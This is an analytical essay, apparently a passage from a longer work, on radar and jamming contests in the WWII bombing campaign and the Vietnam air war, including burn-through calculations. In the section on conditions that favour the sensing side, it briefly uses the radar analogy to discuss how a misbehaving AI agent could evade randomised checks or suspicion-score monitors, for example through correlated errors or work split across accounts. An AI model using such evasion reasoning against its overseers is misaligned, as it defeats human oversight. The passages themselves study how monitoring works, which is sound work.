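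The Germans also replaced their airborne radar with SN-2, which used a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not affect. Most night fighters carried it by early 1944. Fighters could also home on the bombers' own transmissions. Average losses over Germany were 4.1% in November 1943, 4.4% in December and 6.3% in January 1944. In February a raid on Leipzig lost 78 of 823 aircraft, or 9.5%.

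By then Bomber Command had stopped sending Stirlings to Germany, and after Leipzig it withdrew its older Halifaxes too. These withdrawals removed about a third of its heavy bombers from the campaign. Bomber Command also used more aircraft for diversions, which left fewer to bomb the main target. The withdrawals and diversions were virtual attrition, in addition to the aircraft the Germans shot down.

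The worst night was 30–31 March 1944, when Bomber Command sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 95, or 11.9%. The German controllers ignored the diversions, the night was clear, and condensation trails gave the bombers away. Four nights earlier, Bomber Command had lost only 1.3% of the aircraft it sent to Essen. Nearly everything favoured the defences at Nuremberg, so January's average is a better guide to their usual performance.

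Window still protected the bombers from radar-guided guns. O'Dell reports that when strong winds scattered the strips and the aircraft on 24–25 March, those guns accounted for 50 of the 72 bombers lost. The Germans had found ways for fighters to operate without Würzburg radars, but had not restored the radars to full use.

Britain could survive these losses because it could replace them. The number of crews available to Bomber Command rose from 515 in January 1943 to 974 in March 1944. The HyperWar Foundation's *Appendix 3* shows that Bomber Command began 1943 with 882 aircraft in its front-line squadrons and wrote off 2,823 during the year.

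### 100 Group's jamming and decoys

From April 1944 Bomber Command concentrated on France to prepare for the Allied invasion. The share of its bombs dropped on Germany fell from 40% to 8%, and shorter flights exposed crews to less danger. Low overall losses that spring are therefore weak evidence that any electronic measure worked.

When large raids on Germany resumed, 100 Group supported the bombers. Bomber Command had formed it in late 1943 to jam and deceive the German defences and to hunt their night fighters. It was meant to have about 100 aircraft for jamming and decoys, plus four squadrons of fast Mosquito fighters, but it reached full strength only gradually during 1944.

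The group combined several measures on the same night. A line of aircraft with Mandrel jammed the early-warning radars to hide the aircraft assembling behind it. Two dozen aircraft might then emerge from this screen in two lines, each crew dropping a bundle of Window every two seconds, so that they looked like about 500 bombers on a Würzburg radar while the real force appeared somewhere else. American-built bombers flew above the real force carrying Jostle, a 2,000-watt transmitter that drowned out the German fighters' radio channels. Mosquitoes hunted the fighters, and some German pilots began flying as low as 100 feet at night to avoid them.

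The planners kept changing the pattern so that the Germans could not learn it. On 17–18 August 1944 a decoy force headed towards Kiel, and a large number of German fighters took off to meet it. The next night the main force flew to Bremen over much the same area. The Germans took it for another decoy and ignored it, according to Furner's account for the Royal Air Force Historical Society.

The British captured an SN-2 radar in July 1944 and learned how to jam it. Within days, bomber crews were dropping longer foil strips matched to its wavelength, and in October 100 Group added a jammer for it.

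Between August 1944 and January 1945, Bomber Command lost 1.3% of its aircraft on the main night raids. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* records that it lost only 16 crews in 1,402 sorties, or 1.1%, on three autumn raids on Bonn, Stuttgart and Nuremberg. But it lost 3.7% on a raid on Bochum in November. Earlier, on 28–29 July, about two weeks after the capture of SN-2, it lost 22 of 307 aircraft, or 7.2%, on a raid on Hamburg, according to CASPIR, a Canadian database of wartime flights.

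### The whole series

The table combines averages over several months with results from single nights. Loss rates on single nights varied much more, so they show how high or low the rate could go, not its usual level.

| Period or raid | Share lost | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 – February 1941 | Under 2% | Few effective night defences | O'Dell |
| July – November 1941 | 3.5% | Radar-aimed searchlights, first radar-guided fighters | O'Dell |
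| Winter 1941–42 | 2.5% | Lichtenstein not yet in service | O'Dell |
| February – May 1942 | 3.7% | First Lichtenstein radars | O'Dell |
| August – December 1942 | 4.5% | More German radars, against the bomber stream | O'Dell |
| June 1943, major raids | 5.4% | Heavy attacks on the strongly defended Ruhr | Government of Canada |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943 | 1.5% | Window | O'Dell |
| Hamburg, next three raids | 2.2%, 3.6%, 4.1% | Germans begin to adjust | O'Dell |
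| Berlin, end of August 1943 | 7.6% | Commentary and freelance fighters | Government of Canada |
| November 1943 | 4.1% | SN-2 entering service | O'Dell |
| January 1944 | 6.3% | SN-2 widespread | O'Dell |
| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 11.9% | Clear night, failed diversions | O'Dell |
| August 1944 – January 1945, main night raids | 1.3% | 100 Group, German retreat | O'Dell |
| Nuremberg, 16–17 March 1945 | 8.7% | Excellent visibility | O'Dell |

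Averaging by calendar year removes most of the swings in the loss rate. Totals in the Lancaster Archive's *Bomber Command*, which cover all targets by day and night, give loss rates of 2.1% in 1940, 2.9% in 1941, 4.1% in 1942, 3.7% in 1943, 1.7% in 1944 and 0.9% in 1945. These figures rise and fall slowly, with no visible effect from Window.

### Why losses fell in 1944

O'Dell argues that electronic warfare contributed more than anything else to the collapse of the night defences. Other accounts stress Germany's wider problems. Allied armies overran radar and listening stations in France and Belgium, which shortened the warning of each raid. Fuel shortages, caused partly by the bombing, cut pilot training just as casualties rose sharply. The German air force lost 31,000 aircrew between January 1941 and June 1944, and another 13,000 by October.

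O'Dell replies that most of these casualties came in daylight fighting, and that night fighters could still do great damage when jamming did not hinder them. In March 1945 they shot down 8.7% of the 277 Lancasters that attacked Nuremberg in excellent visibility. Earlier that month about 200 night fighters followed bombers home and destroyed 20 bombers over England, where they met no jamming. Adolf Galland, who commanded Germany's fighter arm, blamed jamming for the night fighters' failure in January 1945 and added, "All other reasons are secondary." In trials in Denmark after the surrender, German operators with a nearly intact radar network could not tell decoys from real raids.

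This evidence shows that jamming mattered, but not that it mattered most. An air force short of fuel can still manage an occasional large operation, and a few expert crews can shoot down many bombers on a clear night. O'Dell also picks nights with high losses and then looks for a reason jamming failed. A fairer test would include the clear nights when losses stayed low.

The raid on Bochum in November 1944 supports the argument about territory. German listeners detected the force while it was assembling over the English coast, and cloud over France forced it to take a route that kept it over Germany longer. It presumably had the usual jamming support, yet its losses were nearly three times the average for those months.

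Harris wrote in his official report on the campaign that the jamming offensive reached its full development in September 1944, just as the armies' advance was breaking up the German defences, and that the two together did the damage. He did not try to separate their effects, and he declined to estimate how many bombers jamming had saved. Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, later put the number at about 1,000. *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45*, published on 429sqn.ca, gives total night losses of 7,449, so on Price's estimate they would have been about 13% higher without jamming. It lists the cause of more than a third of losses from July 1942 as unknown, so any such estimate is rough.

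Price had reason to be careful, because British intelligence believed for years that it had successfully jammed X-Gerät, a beam system that guided German bombers in 1940 and 1941. He told a Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar that he later met radio operators from the unit that used it, and none of them could remember the jamming. The raids he examined had been disappointing mostly for other reasons, such as bad weather and too few aircraft to mark the targets.

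On Window's first night the Germans had almost the same fighters, crews, fuel and radar stations as the night before, so it is hard to see what else could have cut bomber losses by two thirds. The effect of 100 Group is impossible to isolate in this way because the group grew while Germany was also losing territory, fuel and trained crews. Its work probably did a great deal to keep bomber losses low, but the figures cannot show that it did more than everything else.

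### An oscillation with rising costs

Bomber losses oscillated until the spring of 1944. They rose with Himmelbett and Lichtenstein, dropped with Window, and rose again with the running commentary and SN-2. Window's advantage was too brief to count as a regime shift, even though it ruined Himmelbett in one night and made the Germans change how they controlled their fighters. Within six weeks, losses on raids on Berlin were higher than losses on raids on Germany had been before Window.

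Both sides increased their efforts at the same time. Germany had 132 serviceable night fighters in December 1941 and 371 in June 1943, and the latest versions needed an extra crew member to handle the equipment for getting through British jamming. Britain had to manufacture about a billion strips of Window a month and maintain a whole group of aircraft whose main job was to protect other aircraft.

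The final year is harder to classify. Losses mostly stayed low, as they might in a settlement, but the Germans were still looking for an answer. They were introducing Jagdschloss, a ground radar designed to work despite jamming, and one controller recalled that it gave him a perfect picture of an approaching raid. They never had enough of these radars, and Germany was defeated before anyone could find out whether the new radar would have raised losses again.

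## Power, distance and bandwidth

Some advantages in the bombing campaign, such as Corona's false orders, depended on the other side's ignorance. Others came from the way radio energy spreads, and these last even when both sides understand them. A short calculation shows how large they are and why they favour the jammer at long range and the radar at short range.

### The echo and the jamming

Suppose an aircraft carries a jammer to hide itself from the radar tracking it. How well this works depends on the distance *R* between the aircraft and the radar, and on seven other quantities.

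| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *Pt* | Power of the radar's pulse | 250,000 W |
| *Gt* | Gain of the radar's antenna | 10,000 |
| *σ* | Radar cross-section of the aircraft | 5 m² |
| *Br* | Bandwidth of the radar's receiver | 1 MHz |
| *Pj* | Power of the jammer | 100 W |
| *Gj* | Gain of the jammer's antenna | 4 |
| *Bj* | Bandwidth that the jamming fills | 1 MHz or 100 MHz |

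Gain measures how tightly an antenna focuses its power. An antenna with a gain of 10,000 sends 10,000 times as much power along its beam as it would if it radiated equally in every direction. The radar cross-section is an area that measures how well the aircraft reflects radar, and it can be much larger or smaller than the aircraft's physical size. Bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies that a transmitter fills or a receiver accepts.

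At distance *R*, the radar's power has spread over a sphere of area 4π*R*². The aircraft therefore receives *Pt Gt* / (4π*R*²) watts per square metre and reflects *σ* times that. On the way back, the reflected power spreads over a second sphere of the same size, so the echo reaches the radar with a strength of

*S* = *Pt Gt σ* / (4π*R*²)².

The jamming makes only the one trip. If it fills a wider band than the receiver accepts, only the fraction *Br*/*Bj* counts, so its strength is

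*J* = (*Pj Gj* / 4π*R*²) × (*Br* / *Bj*).

The echo falls with the fourth power of distance and the jamming with the square. Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times stronger and the jamming only four times stronger. Both enter the radar's antenna from the same direction, so the size of that antenna affects them equally and cancels out of the ratio:

*J*/*S* = 4π *Pj Gj R*² *Br* / (*Pt Gt σ Bj*).

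FAS's *Countermeasures*, a chapter from a US Navy textbook, uses "leverage" to mean the advantage a jammer has because its signal travels only one way. In its example, an aircraft 50 km away reflects 0.4 W, while its jammer sends the equivalent of 400 W towards the radar. If the jamming fits the receiver's bandwidth, it is about 1,000 times stronger than the echo.

Setting *J*/*S* to 1 and solving for *R* gives the burn-through range:

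*R* = √[*Pt Gt σ Bj* / (4π *Pj Gj Br*)].

If the jammer concentrates its power in the radar's 1 MHz band, the burn-through range is about 1.6 km. At that distance the aircraft reflects 400 W, as much as its jammer sends. If the jammer spreads its 100 W over 100 MHz instead, the burn-through range increases by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to about 16 km. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.6 km in about six seconds and 16 km in about a minute, so the difference could decide whether a missile crew has time to fire.

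These ranges are approximate. FAS notes that the cross-section of an aircraft or ship can vary by a factor of 1,000 with the viewing angle, which would change the burn-through range by a factor of about 32. The ranges also assume that jamming stops working when the echo is equally strong. Depending on the receiver, jamming may have to be several times stronger than the echo to hide the aircraft, or it may work while weaker. If it must be at least *m* times as strong, the burn-through range grows by √*m*. With *m* = 4, the two ranges in the example double to 3.2 km and 32 km.

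Adjusting the radar's detection threshold does not change this ratio. Many receivers raise the threshold automatically as noise increases, to keep the false-alarm rate constant. This prevents false targets from filling the operator's screen, but weak real echoes then fall below the threshold too. Under severe jamming, FAS points out, the result can be the same as turning off the receiver.

The example also makes the two transmitters look more unequal than they are. If the radar sends 500 pulses a second, each lasting one microsecond, its average power is only 125 W. A noise jammer has to transmit all the time, so its average power is 100 W, nearly as much as the radar's. A jammer that returns false echoes needs much less average power, because it transmits only in short pulses. A ground radar still has an advantage in power, since its owner can add generators and a bigger antenna, while an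 aircraft has to carry its jammer. But doubling the burn-through range takes four times the power.

An air force can have one aircraft jam from a safe distance instead of putting a jammer on every aircraft. As the attacking aircraft approaches, its echo then gets stronger while the jamming stays the same, so burn-through comes earlier. If the example's jammer stays 100 km from the radar, in line with the attacker, the burn-through range is the square root of 1.6 × 100, or about 12.6 km instead of 1.6 km. Flying the jammer ahead of the attackers uses its power better but exposes it to the weapons in the area.

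A distant jammer that is out of line with the attacker is even less effective, because the radar's antenna points away from the jammer when it points at the attacker. Ward and Naka (2000), in *Long-Range UHF Radars for Ground Control of Airborne Interceptors*, describe an American test radar built on Boston Hill in Massachusetts in the late 1950s. Over nearly half the circle, its antenna was about 5,000 times less sensitive than in its beam. Weakening the jamming by that much would increase the detection range from 12.6 km to about 106 km, provided the radar could detect the aircraft that far away without jamming.

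### The carcinotron and frequency agility

Because of the bandwidth term, the sensing side can weaken a jammer without using more power. A 1,000 W jammer that fills a 10 MHz band puts 100 W into each megahertz, but only 10 W if it has to fill 100 MHz. Engineers call narrow jamming spot jamming and wide jamming barrage jamming. The evading side would prefer spot jamming, but it has to know the radar's frequency to use it.

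Early radars made this easy because most could not change frequency quickly. Their transmitters generally used a magnetron, a tube whose physical dimensions set its frequency, so a jammer could find that frequency and stay on it. Jamming several radars on different frequencies still required several jammers or one that divided its power.

The carcinotron, a tube developed by the French company CSF, threatened to remove even that protection. A single input voltage controlled its frequency, so it could switch between radars almost at once, or sweep across a whole band so fast that the noise seemed continuous. Late in 1953 the British put one in a transport aircraft and tested it against the Type 80, their newest long-range radar. Noise filled the screen, and the jammer worked even when the aircraft was below the radar's horizon. Operators could see other aircraft only when they were at least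 20 miles to either side of it. British engineers feared that the carcinotron would make long-range radar useless.

Radar designers responded with a different transmitter tube, the klystron. A klystron amplifies whatever signal it receives, within limits, so a radar could use a different frequency for each pulse, a technique called frequency agility. A jammer that doesn't know the next frequency has to spread its power over the whole range. If a radar with a 1 MHz receiver hops unpredictably over 100 MHz, the distance at which it can detect the target despite the jamming increases from 1.6 km to 16 km in the example.

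The jammer could instead listen for each pulse and retune. But the pulse starts back as an echo the moment it reaches the jammer's aircraft, so the jammer's noise arrives after the echo. If retuning takes ten microseconds, the noise covers only distances at least 1.5 km beyond the aircraft, so it can hide other aircraft there but not the jammer's own. Similarly, the Boston Hill radar varied the interval between its pulses so that a jammer that repeated them could not predict the next pulse and send a false echo before it arrived.

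Britain's first design for an agile radar, Blue Riband, also relied on sheer power. It was to have four antennas, each 75 feet wide, on a turntable running on railway track. The designers assumed that a jammer could put 10 W into every megahertz, and calculated that an aircraft 200 miles away would reflect 11.4 W per megahertz. That was just enough for burn-through, if the echo only had to match the jamming. They also rejected a simpler design that steered the beam up and down by changing the frequency, because an aircraft at a given angle would always have met the same frequency and its jammer could have stayed there.

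Blue Riband was too expensive for a threat that seemed likely to give way to ballistic missiles, so the RAF bought a smaller version, the Type 85, with twelve transmitters of 4.5 megawatts each. Cost estimates for its radar network rose from £30 million to as much as £100 million before the government reduced the plan to three main stations, at around £60 million. Although physics favored the radar over the jammer, the RAF did not receive its first Type 85 until June 1967, more than 13 years after the carcinotron test. By the time all three stations were ready, planners expected a different kind of war and already considered the network obsolete. No enemy ever jammed the Type 85 in war, so its performance is known only from calculations and trials.

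The United States also used frequency diversity, spreading its radars across different bands. Ward and Naka explain that American ground radars were drifting towards two bands, near 1,300 and 2,900 MHz. The Air Force commissioned designs for six new types between 214 and 5,900 MHz, and manufacturers built four of them in quantity. A bomber force would have needed an equally varied set of countermeasures, leaving less room for bombs. The designers expected this virtual attrition, but it is not a measured loss. Naka had led the development of the Boston Hill radar, which gave him a stake in the idea.

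Components limited a radar's frequency agility. The first klystrons at Boston Hill could change frequency quickly only within about 2% of their central frequency, or 8.5 MHz. Later klystrons extended this to 12%, or about 51 MHz. This sixfold increase would have multiplied the burn-through range by about 2.4 against a jammer that had to fill the whole available band.

Noise jamming also gives away an aircraft's direction, although it hides its distance, according to radartutorial.eu's *Self Protection Jammer*. Two radars in different places can combine their directions to locate the aircraft. This becomes confusing with several jammers. If two stations each draw lines towards three jammers, the lines cross at nine points, only three of which are aircraft positions. The RAF built a network that compared the jamming received at different stations to work out which signals came from the same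 aircraft, and stronger jamming made this easier.

### Pulse compression, monopulse and stealth

Pulse compression effectively raises *Pt*, the power of the pulse. A longer pulse puts more energy on the aircraft, but a plain pulse of 25 microseconds spreads every echo over 3.75 km. A radar with pulse compression changes the frequency steadily during the pulse. The receiver then delays the earlier frequencies more than the later ones, so the whole echo is compressed into, say, one microsecond. Random noise isn't compressed in the same way because it lacks this pattern.

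In the example, a pulse 25 times as long at the same 250 kW would act like a one-microsecond pulse of 6.25 MW. The burn-through range would rise fivefold, from 1.6 km to about 7.9 km, and the radar could still separate aircraft 150 m apart. However, the transmitter would have to supply 25 times the average power, and the radar could not receive while transmitting, so it would miss echoes from within 3.75 km. A jammer that stores the pulse and returns an exact copy also benefits from compression.

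Monopulse tracking changes *m*, the ratio the jammer needs, but none of the quantities that make up *J*/*S*. Many earlier tracking radars swung their beam in a small circle around the target and turned the antenna toward the side where the echo was stronger. An aircraft could detect the rhythm of the circling beam and send back strong pulses when the real echo was weak, which drove the antenna in the wrong direction.

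A monopulse radar receives each echo through several beams at once, each pointed in a slightly different direction, and compares their signals. A pulse that arrives twice as strong is twice as strong in every beam, so a jammer cannot mislead the radar about direction by varying its strength from one pulse to the next. Powerful noise from the aircraft may even make its direction clearer. According to FAS, a listener also cannot tell from the radar's transmissions how it tracks.

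Because monopulse defeated the easier countermeasure, the evading side had to use more than one source, which was harder to do. In a technique called cross-eye, transmitters at two separate points on an aircraft, such as the wingtips, send back copies of the pulse that are exactly out of step. Together the copies distort the wave arriving at the radar, so the antenna turns away from the aircraft.

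Stealth, or low-reflection design, reduces the cross-section *σ*. Designers shape the aircraft to send most of the reflection away from the radar, and cover parts of the aircraft with materials that absorb radio energy. Without jamming, detection range is proportional to the fourth root of *σ*, so cutting *σ* by a factor of 1,000 would reduce a range of 200 km to about 36 km. Burn-through range is proportional to the square root of *σ*, so the same cut would reduce it from 1.6 km to about 50 m. Alternatively, the aircraft could keep its burn-through range at 1.6 km with a 0.1 W jammer instead of a 100 W one.

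Stealth is therefore the main case here in which physics strongly favours the evading side. It also requires no transmission that could reveal the aircraft's direction. But *σ* varies with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency, as the loss of an F-117 over Serbia probably showed. A separate receiver may also pick up energy scattered away from the radar.

### Conditions that favour the sensing side

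Three conditions helped radar against jamming. The jammer had to cover every option, while the radar used one at a time. The radar could add up evidence over time. Its echo also grew stronger relative to the jamming as the aircraft came closer. None of these conditions is specific to radio, but each depends on circumstances that may be missing elsewhere.

Variety helps the sensing side only if the evading side must give up something it cannot easily replace to cover more options. A jamming aircraft has limited power, so each extra megahertz it covers weakens its jamming at the other frequencies. If it covers only half the frequencies, at twice the strength, half of the radar's pulses get through unjammed. The sensing side must also choose among its options unpredictably, and those options must work in practice. Ward and Naka report that the Boston Hill radar had to avoid frequencies near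 440 MHz because another radar about 20 miles away was using them.

A sensor loses the advantage of having several options if one countermeasure works against all of them. Stealth does this to radar within the frequencies it is designed for. A developer who chose at random among ten checks on an AI agent would likewise gain little if one disguise passed all ten, or if the agent could find out which check was running before it acted. The advantage depends on which side has to divide its effort, and that can be the sensing side, as it is for the defender in Bono's model of break-ins through several routes.

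Adding up evidence works because an echo repeats while noise varies. If a radar adds *n* echoes exactly in step, their combined power grows by a factor of *n*², while the power of random noise grows only by *n*. The ratio of echo to noise therefore improves by a factor of *n*, and the burn-through range by √*n*. The Type 80's narrow beam swept past each aircraft so quickly that only three to five pulses struck it. Blue Riband's turntable was to rotate at an eighth of the speed, which would have let about eight times as many pulses strike each aircraft and increased the burn-through range by a factor of up to 2.8. Changing frequency with every pulse makes it harder to add echoes in step, so a radar can't always have the full benefit of both. Comparing echoes over time also helps against false ones, since a computer can reject a target that appears only once or moves in a way no aircraft could.

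Outside radio, this needs readings whose errors are largely independent. Suppose a monitor gives each of an agent's actions a suspicion score, and a misbehaving agent's scores average half a standard deviation above normal. One score is almost no evidence. The average of 36 independent scores would be three of its own standard deviations above normal, which is strong evidence. But if the errors in any two scores had a correlation of just 0.1, the average would be only 1.4 standard deviations above normal, and adding more scores could never raise that above 1.6. Errors would be correlated in this way if the monitor always misread some habit of the agent. The monitor must also know which actions belong together, much as a radar must match each new echo to the right aircraft, and this is harder when someone splits a job among many accounts.

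A radar overcomes jamming more easily at close range because its signal has to travel to the target and back, while the jamming travels only one way. This mattered even in 1982, during the Falklands War. British Vulcan bombers still carried carcinotron jammers, but their crews used borrowed American jammers instead because planners expected Argentine radars to defeat the carcinotrons, at least at close range.

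Burn-through helps the sensing side only if the evading side has to come close. A bomber that drops its bombs over a city has to pass the radars around the city, but one that releases a missile from 50 km away never comes within a burn-through range of 16 km. The sensing side also needs enough time to act after the echo appears.

As an AI monitor gains more access to a model, for example through probes of its internal activity, real evidence might similarly grow faster than the disguise. But no law like the fourth power of distance guarantees this, so developers would have to measure it using models that are trying to hide something.

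## Speed of adaptation in Vietnam and Ukraine

Physics limits what a jammer or radar can do, but the equipment and habits on each side can change within days. Suppose the sensing side takes *S* months to counter each new measure the evading side introduces, and the evading side then takes *E* months to produce the next one. The evading side leads for *S*/(*S* + *E*) of the time. If the sensing side takes two months and the evading side takes four, the evading side leads for a third of the time. If both become twice as fast, the share is still a third, but each lead lasts half as long.

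The air war over North Vietnam violated three assumptions behind this formula, in which only relative speed matters and the side that adapts faster wins. The assumptions are that every measure works completely until it fails completely, that neither side runs out of anything, and that the contest affects nothing else.

### The SA-2 and the signals it gave away

In Vietnam, the North Vietnamese air defence was the sensing side and the American aircraft were the evading side. On 24 July 1965 an SA-2, a Soviet-built surface-to-air missile, destroyed an American F-4 fighter and damaged the other three in its formation. According to Barker (1994), in *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel*, the Soviet Union had already shown the missile in a Moscow parade in 1957 and used it against an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. According to White (2014), in *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker*, the US Air Force had thought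 of it as a threat to strategic bombers, and had put jammers in its B-52s but not in its fighters.

An SA-2 battalion had six launchers, a search radar that could detect aircraft about 100 nautical miles away, and a more precise radar called Fan Song. Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, a US Air Force history, describes Fan Song as having two trough-shaped antennas, one scanning from side to side and the other up and down. The radar's operators could watch several aircraft but attack only one at a time. They needed about 75 seconds to find a target, lock on and launch, and another 30 to 40 seconds to switch to the next.

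Fan Song tracked both the aircraft and a beacon on the missile, which did not track the aircraft itself. A computer calculated where their paths should meet, and a separate dish antenna sent steering commands to the missile. Near that point, another command armed the warhead, and a small radar fuse detonated it.

This arrangement gave American crews four signals. The tracking beams showed that a radar was tracking them. Some 30 to 40 seconds before launch, the radar's operators doubled the pulse rate to sharpen their picture. The steering commands began no later than four seconds after launch and confirmed that a missile was in the air. The missile's beacon transmitted throughout the flight. The crews could use the first three signals as warnings, and could jam the tracking beams or the beacon's signal.

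The missile could reach about 17 nautical miles, but it could not hit anything within five miles of the launcher or, in 1965, below about 3,000 feet. It was 35 feet long and turned badly, so a pilot who saw it coming could evade it by diving towards it, waiting until it changed direction to follow, and pulling up sharply.

### Moves and countermoves, 1965 to 1968

The first American responses failed. Three days after the loss of the F-4, 46 fighter-bombers attacked two suspected missile sites at very low level. By Nalty's count, the force lost six aircraft to gunfire and a collision, and photographs suggested that one of the sites was a decoy.

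The Air Force then tried to find sites and bomb them before they moved. This took six to eight hours using photographs from reconnaissance aircraft. Using unmanned aircraft to provoke the radars into transmitting cut the time to about three hours, but this gained the Americans almost nothing, because a missile battalion could pack up and leave in three hours.

They solved this by putting the search equipment in an aircraft that could lead the attack. The Wild Weasel was a two-seat fighter with receivers that showed the direction of a Fan Song and warned of a launch. The second crewman interpreted the signals while the pilot flew. On 22 December 1965, 151 days after the first SA-2 success, a Wild Weasel led bombers to a missile site, which they destroyed. Barker uses the programme to argue that a new device becomes useful only when its operators have worked out the training and tactics for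 it.

From April 1966 the Wild Weasels also carried Shrike, a missile that homed on radar transmissions. Fan Song crews found that switching off made Shrike lose its target, but any missile they were guiding lost its target too. As a compromise, they relied on search radars and ground observers for early tracking and cut their own transmitting time from 10 or 12 minutes to three or less. Some crews went further and kept Fan Song ready but not transmitting until the aircraft were in range. They then switched on at the higher pulse rate, so American receivers had no doubling of the pulse rate to detect. These tactics required practice and good communications but very little new equipment.

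Crews who switch off their radars may survive, but they cannot guide a missile by radar while the radar is off. Hits are therefore a poor measure of an anti-radar missile's value. Nalty reports that the Air Force fired 908 of these missiles between April and September 1972, with three confirmed hits and 96 possible ones. The same missiles caused 185 working radars to shut down, in some cases while an SA-2 was on its way to a target.

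The other main American countermeasure, a jamming pod that hung under a fighter, took much longer to arrive, although the idea was already old. By the end of 1963 the Air Force was testing a pod for use against Fan Song. The pods it sent to the war in the spring of 1965 could not withstand high-speed flight. A sturdier version reached Thailand for combat trials in September 1966 and became standard equipment early in 1967, about 18 months after the first SA-2 success.

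The pods worked best when four aircraft flew hundreds of feet apart, so that their jamming noise overlapped and gave the radar only a rough direction. *Archie to SAM* (Werrell, 2005) reports that the pods let pilots fly at 10,000 to 17,000 feet, out of reach of the lighter guns. In one heavily defended zone, the Air Force's pod-carrying units lost five aircraft in the first nine months of 1967, while the Navy, which did not adopt the pods, lost about 20. The gap suggests that the pods reduced losses, but the comparison does not adjust for how many missions each service flew or for the different jammers built into some Navy aircraft.

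North Vietnamese crews learned to track American aircraft by their jamming instead of their radar echoes. The noise revealed the aircraft's direction, as it had for British radar operators, and brief transmissions from widely separated radars supplied the range. Some crews also tuned their Fan Song radars to a slightly lower frequency that the American jamming pods did not cover. In November 1967, SA-2s shot down eight aircraft in four days. American investigators found that the pilots had also been bunching together to bomb more accurately, so their jamming came from a smaller area and was easier to target. Commanders immediately ordered wider formations and new frequency settings.

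The following month the Americans began to jam the beacon on the missile, so the ground crew could not see where to steer it. From then until 1 April 1968, North Vietnamese crews fired nearly 500 missiles at radar-hunting aircraft and brought down only three. Two of those three aircraft had been jamming the tracking beam instead of the beacon.

Missile crews got around the jamming of their tracking beams by having an operator follow the aircraft by eye through a sight mounted on the antenna. Werrell dates this to the autumn of 1967, while Nalty says the sights arrived in 1968. The sights were useless in cloud, and the missile still needed its beacon and steering commands. But they also let crews set an ambush, in which one Fan Song transmitted to hold the pilots' attention while another site aimed by eye and fired from an unexpected direction.

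### What missiles per aircraft leaves out

It is fairly certain that North Vietnam's SA-2 missiles became less effective between 1965 and 1968, but sources disagree about 1966 and 1967. By Werrell's count, the North Vietnamese fired almost 18 missiles for each aircraft they shot down in 1965, 35 in 1966, 57 in 1967 and 107 in 1968, which suggests steady American progress. Other compilations give almost the same figures for 1965 and 1968, but one has 63 in 1966 and only 33 in 1967, which would mean that the missile crews recovered much of their effectiveness just as the pods became common. Air Power Australia's *SAM Effectiveness* also finds that sources vary, though it accepts that the number increased over time.

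The ratio of missiles fired to aircraft shot down also depends on how freely crews fire. A battalion that launches three missiles at every target will have a worse ratio than one that waits for a clear shot, even if it shoots down more aircraft. The ratio depends on the target too. In 1972 the North Vietnamese introduced the SA-7, a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile. By Werrell's figures, they fired about two for each helicopter they shot down, ten for each slow aeroplane and 135 for the single F-4.

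A more serious problem is that the SA-2 could help destroy an aircraft without hitting it. Pilots flew low to get below the missile's reach or dodge one in flight, which put them within range of thousands of guns. Over North Vietnam, guns caused 72% of American aircraft losses and SA-2s caused 19%. White, who counted the losses of 1967 one by one, attributes about 20% to the SA-2, nearly 55% to anti-aircraft artillery and 9% to lighter automatic weapons.

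No one can say how many aircraft were lost to guns because the missile had forced them to fly low. Guns were already shooting down aircraft before July 1965, and many missions would have flown low anyway. But the jamming pods provide some evidence, because when they allowed pilots to return to medium height, the main benefit was escape from the guns. A countermeasure that beats one sensor may therefore help or harm its user mainly by changing how exposed the user is to another.

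Missiles also made pilots drop their bombs early so that they could manoeuvre. Their missions failed, but the aircraft returned safely, so lists of losses don't include them.

The other hidden loss came from using aircraft to protect the attackers. Between April and October 1972 the Air Force flew 9,315 sorties (individual aircraft flights) in its campaign against North Vietnam, but only 2,346 of them attacked a target. About three others supported each of these, and Werrell notes that this excludes tankers and reconnaissance aircraft. On the largest B-52 raid that December, 99 aircraft supported 120 bombers, so about 45% of the force was there for protection. This was virtual attrition, though some of the support was there to counter enemy fighters rather than missiles.

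Each mission now took more resources, but better bombs partly made up for this by sharply reducing the total needed to destroy targets such as the Thanh Hoa bridge. The Americans had flown 871 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft without putting it out of use. On 13 May 1972, four flights of F-4s used guided bombs to bring down its western span without losses.

White calculates that the Americans lost one aircraft for every 591 sorties in 1967 and one for every 777 in the main campaign of 1972. An earlier history, using different counts, found that the loss rate rose from one in 650 sorties to one in 555. White's figures are probably more reliable because they draw on operational reports that the Air Force has since declassified. The improvement was modest for five years of work, but the defences had also grown.

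### The B-52 raids of December 1972

In Operation Linebacker II, B-52s attacked the area around Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 to 29 December 1972, with a pause on Christmas Day. During the operation, the two sides exchanged countermeasures within days, a process that had previously taken years.

The bombers carried far more jamming power than any fighter, but when a B-52 banked steeply after dropping its bombs, the strongest part of its jamming swung away from the radar below. A missile crew had exploited this on 22 November. It followed a bomber's jamming without transmitting, waited for the turn, switched on its Fan Song radar just long enough to fix the bomber's position, and fired two missiles. The pilot headed for an airfield in Thailand but lost control about 12 nautical miles short of it.

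Planners kept the steep turn anyway, because they expected the shorter time over the missile sites to outweigh the lost jamming. They also sent three waves a night along the same route. On the first night the North Vietnamese shot down three bombers, all during the turn. On the second night they shot down none, and one aircraft commander later said there had seemed "no reason to change tactics at this point". On the third night they shot down six.

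One night without losses was poor evidence that the tactics worked. If the defenders shot down an average of three bombers a night, they would have shot down none on about one night in 20. Chaff also gave much less protection than planned. On the third night, because of wind, only four of the 27 three-bomber groups it was meant to protect were inside it when they dropped their bombs and turned.

Tactics then changed quickly. Twenty-four of the 30 bombers flew straight on and left over the sea on 21 December. Crews shifted more of their jamming to the missile's beacon. Aircraft began to spread chaff in wide blankets instead of narrow corridors, which raised the share of protected bombers to about 85%. On 26 December, 120 bombers attacked ten targets within 15 minutes. By the next night, according to *Patterns and Predictability*, the bombers were using several approach headings, widely separated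 heights and varied turns.

The North Vietnamese surprised the Americans with a gun-aiming radar modified to guide missiles on a frequency that the Americans could neither detect nor jam. Within about a week, B-52 crews had orders to use a jammer built to disrupt the radars of enemy fighters. Anti-radar missiles tuned to the new frequency did not arrive until 27 December.

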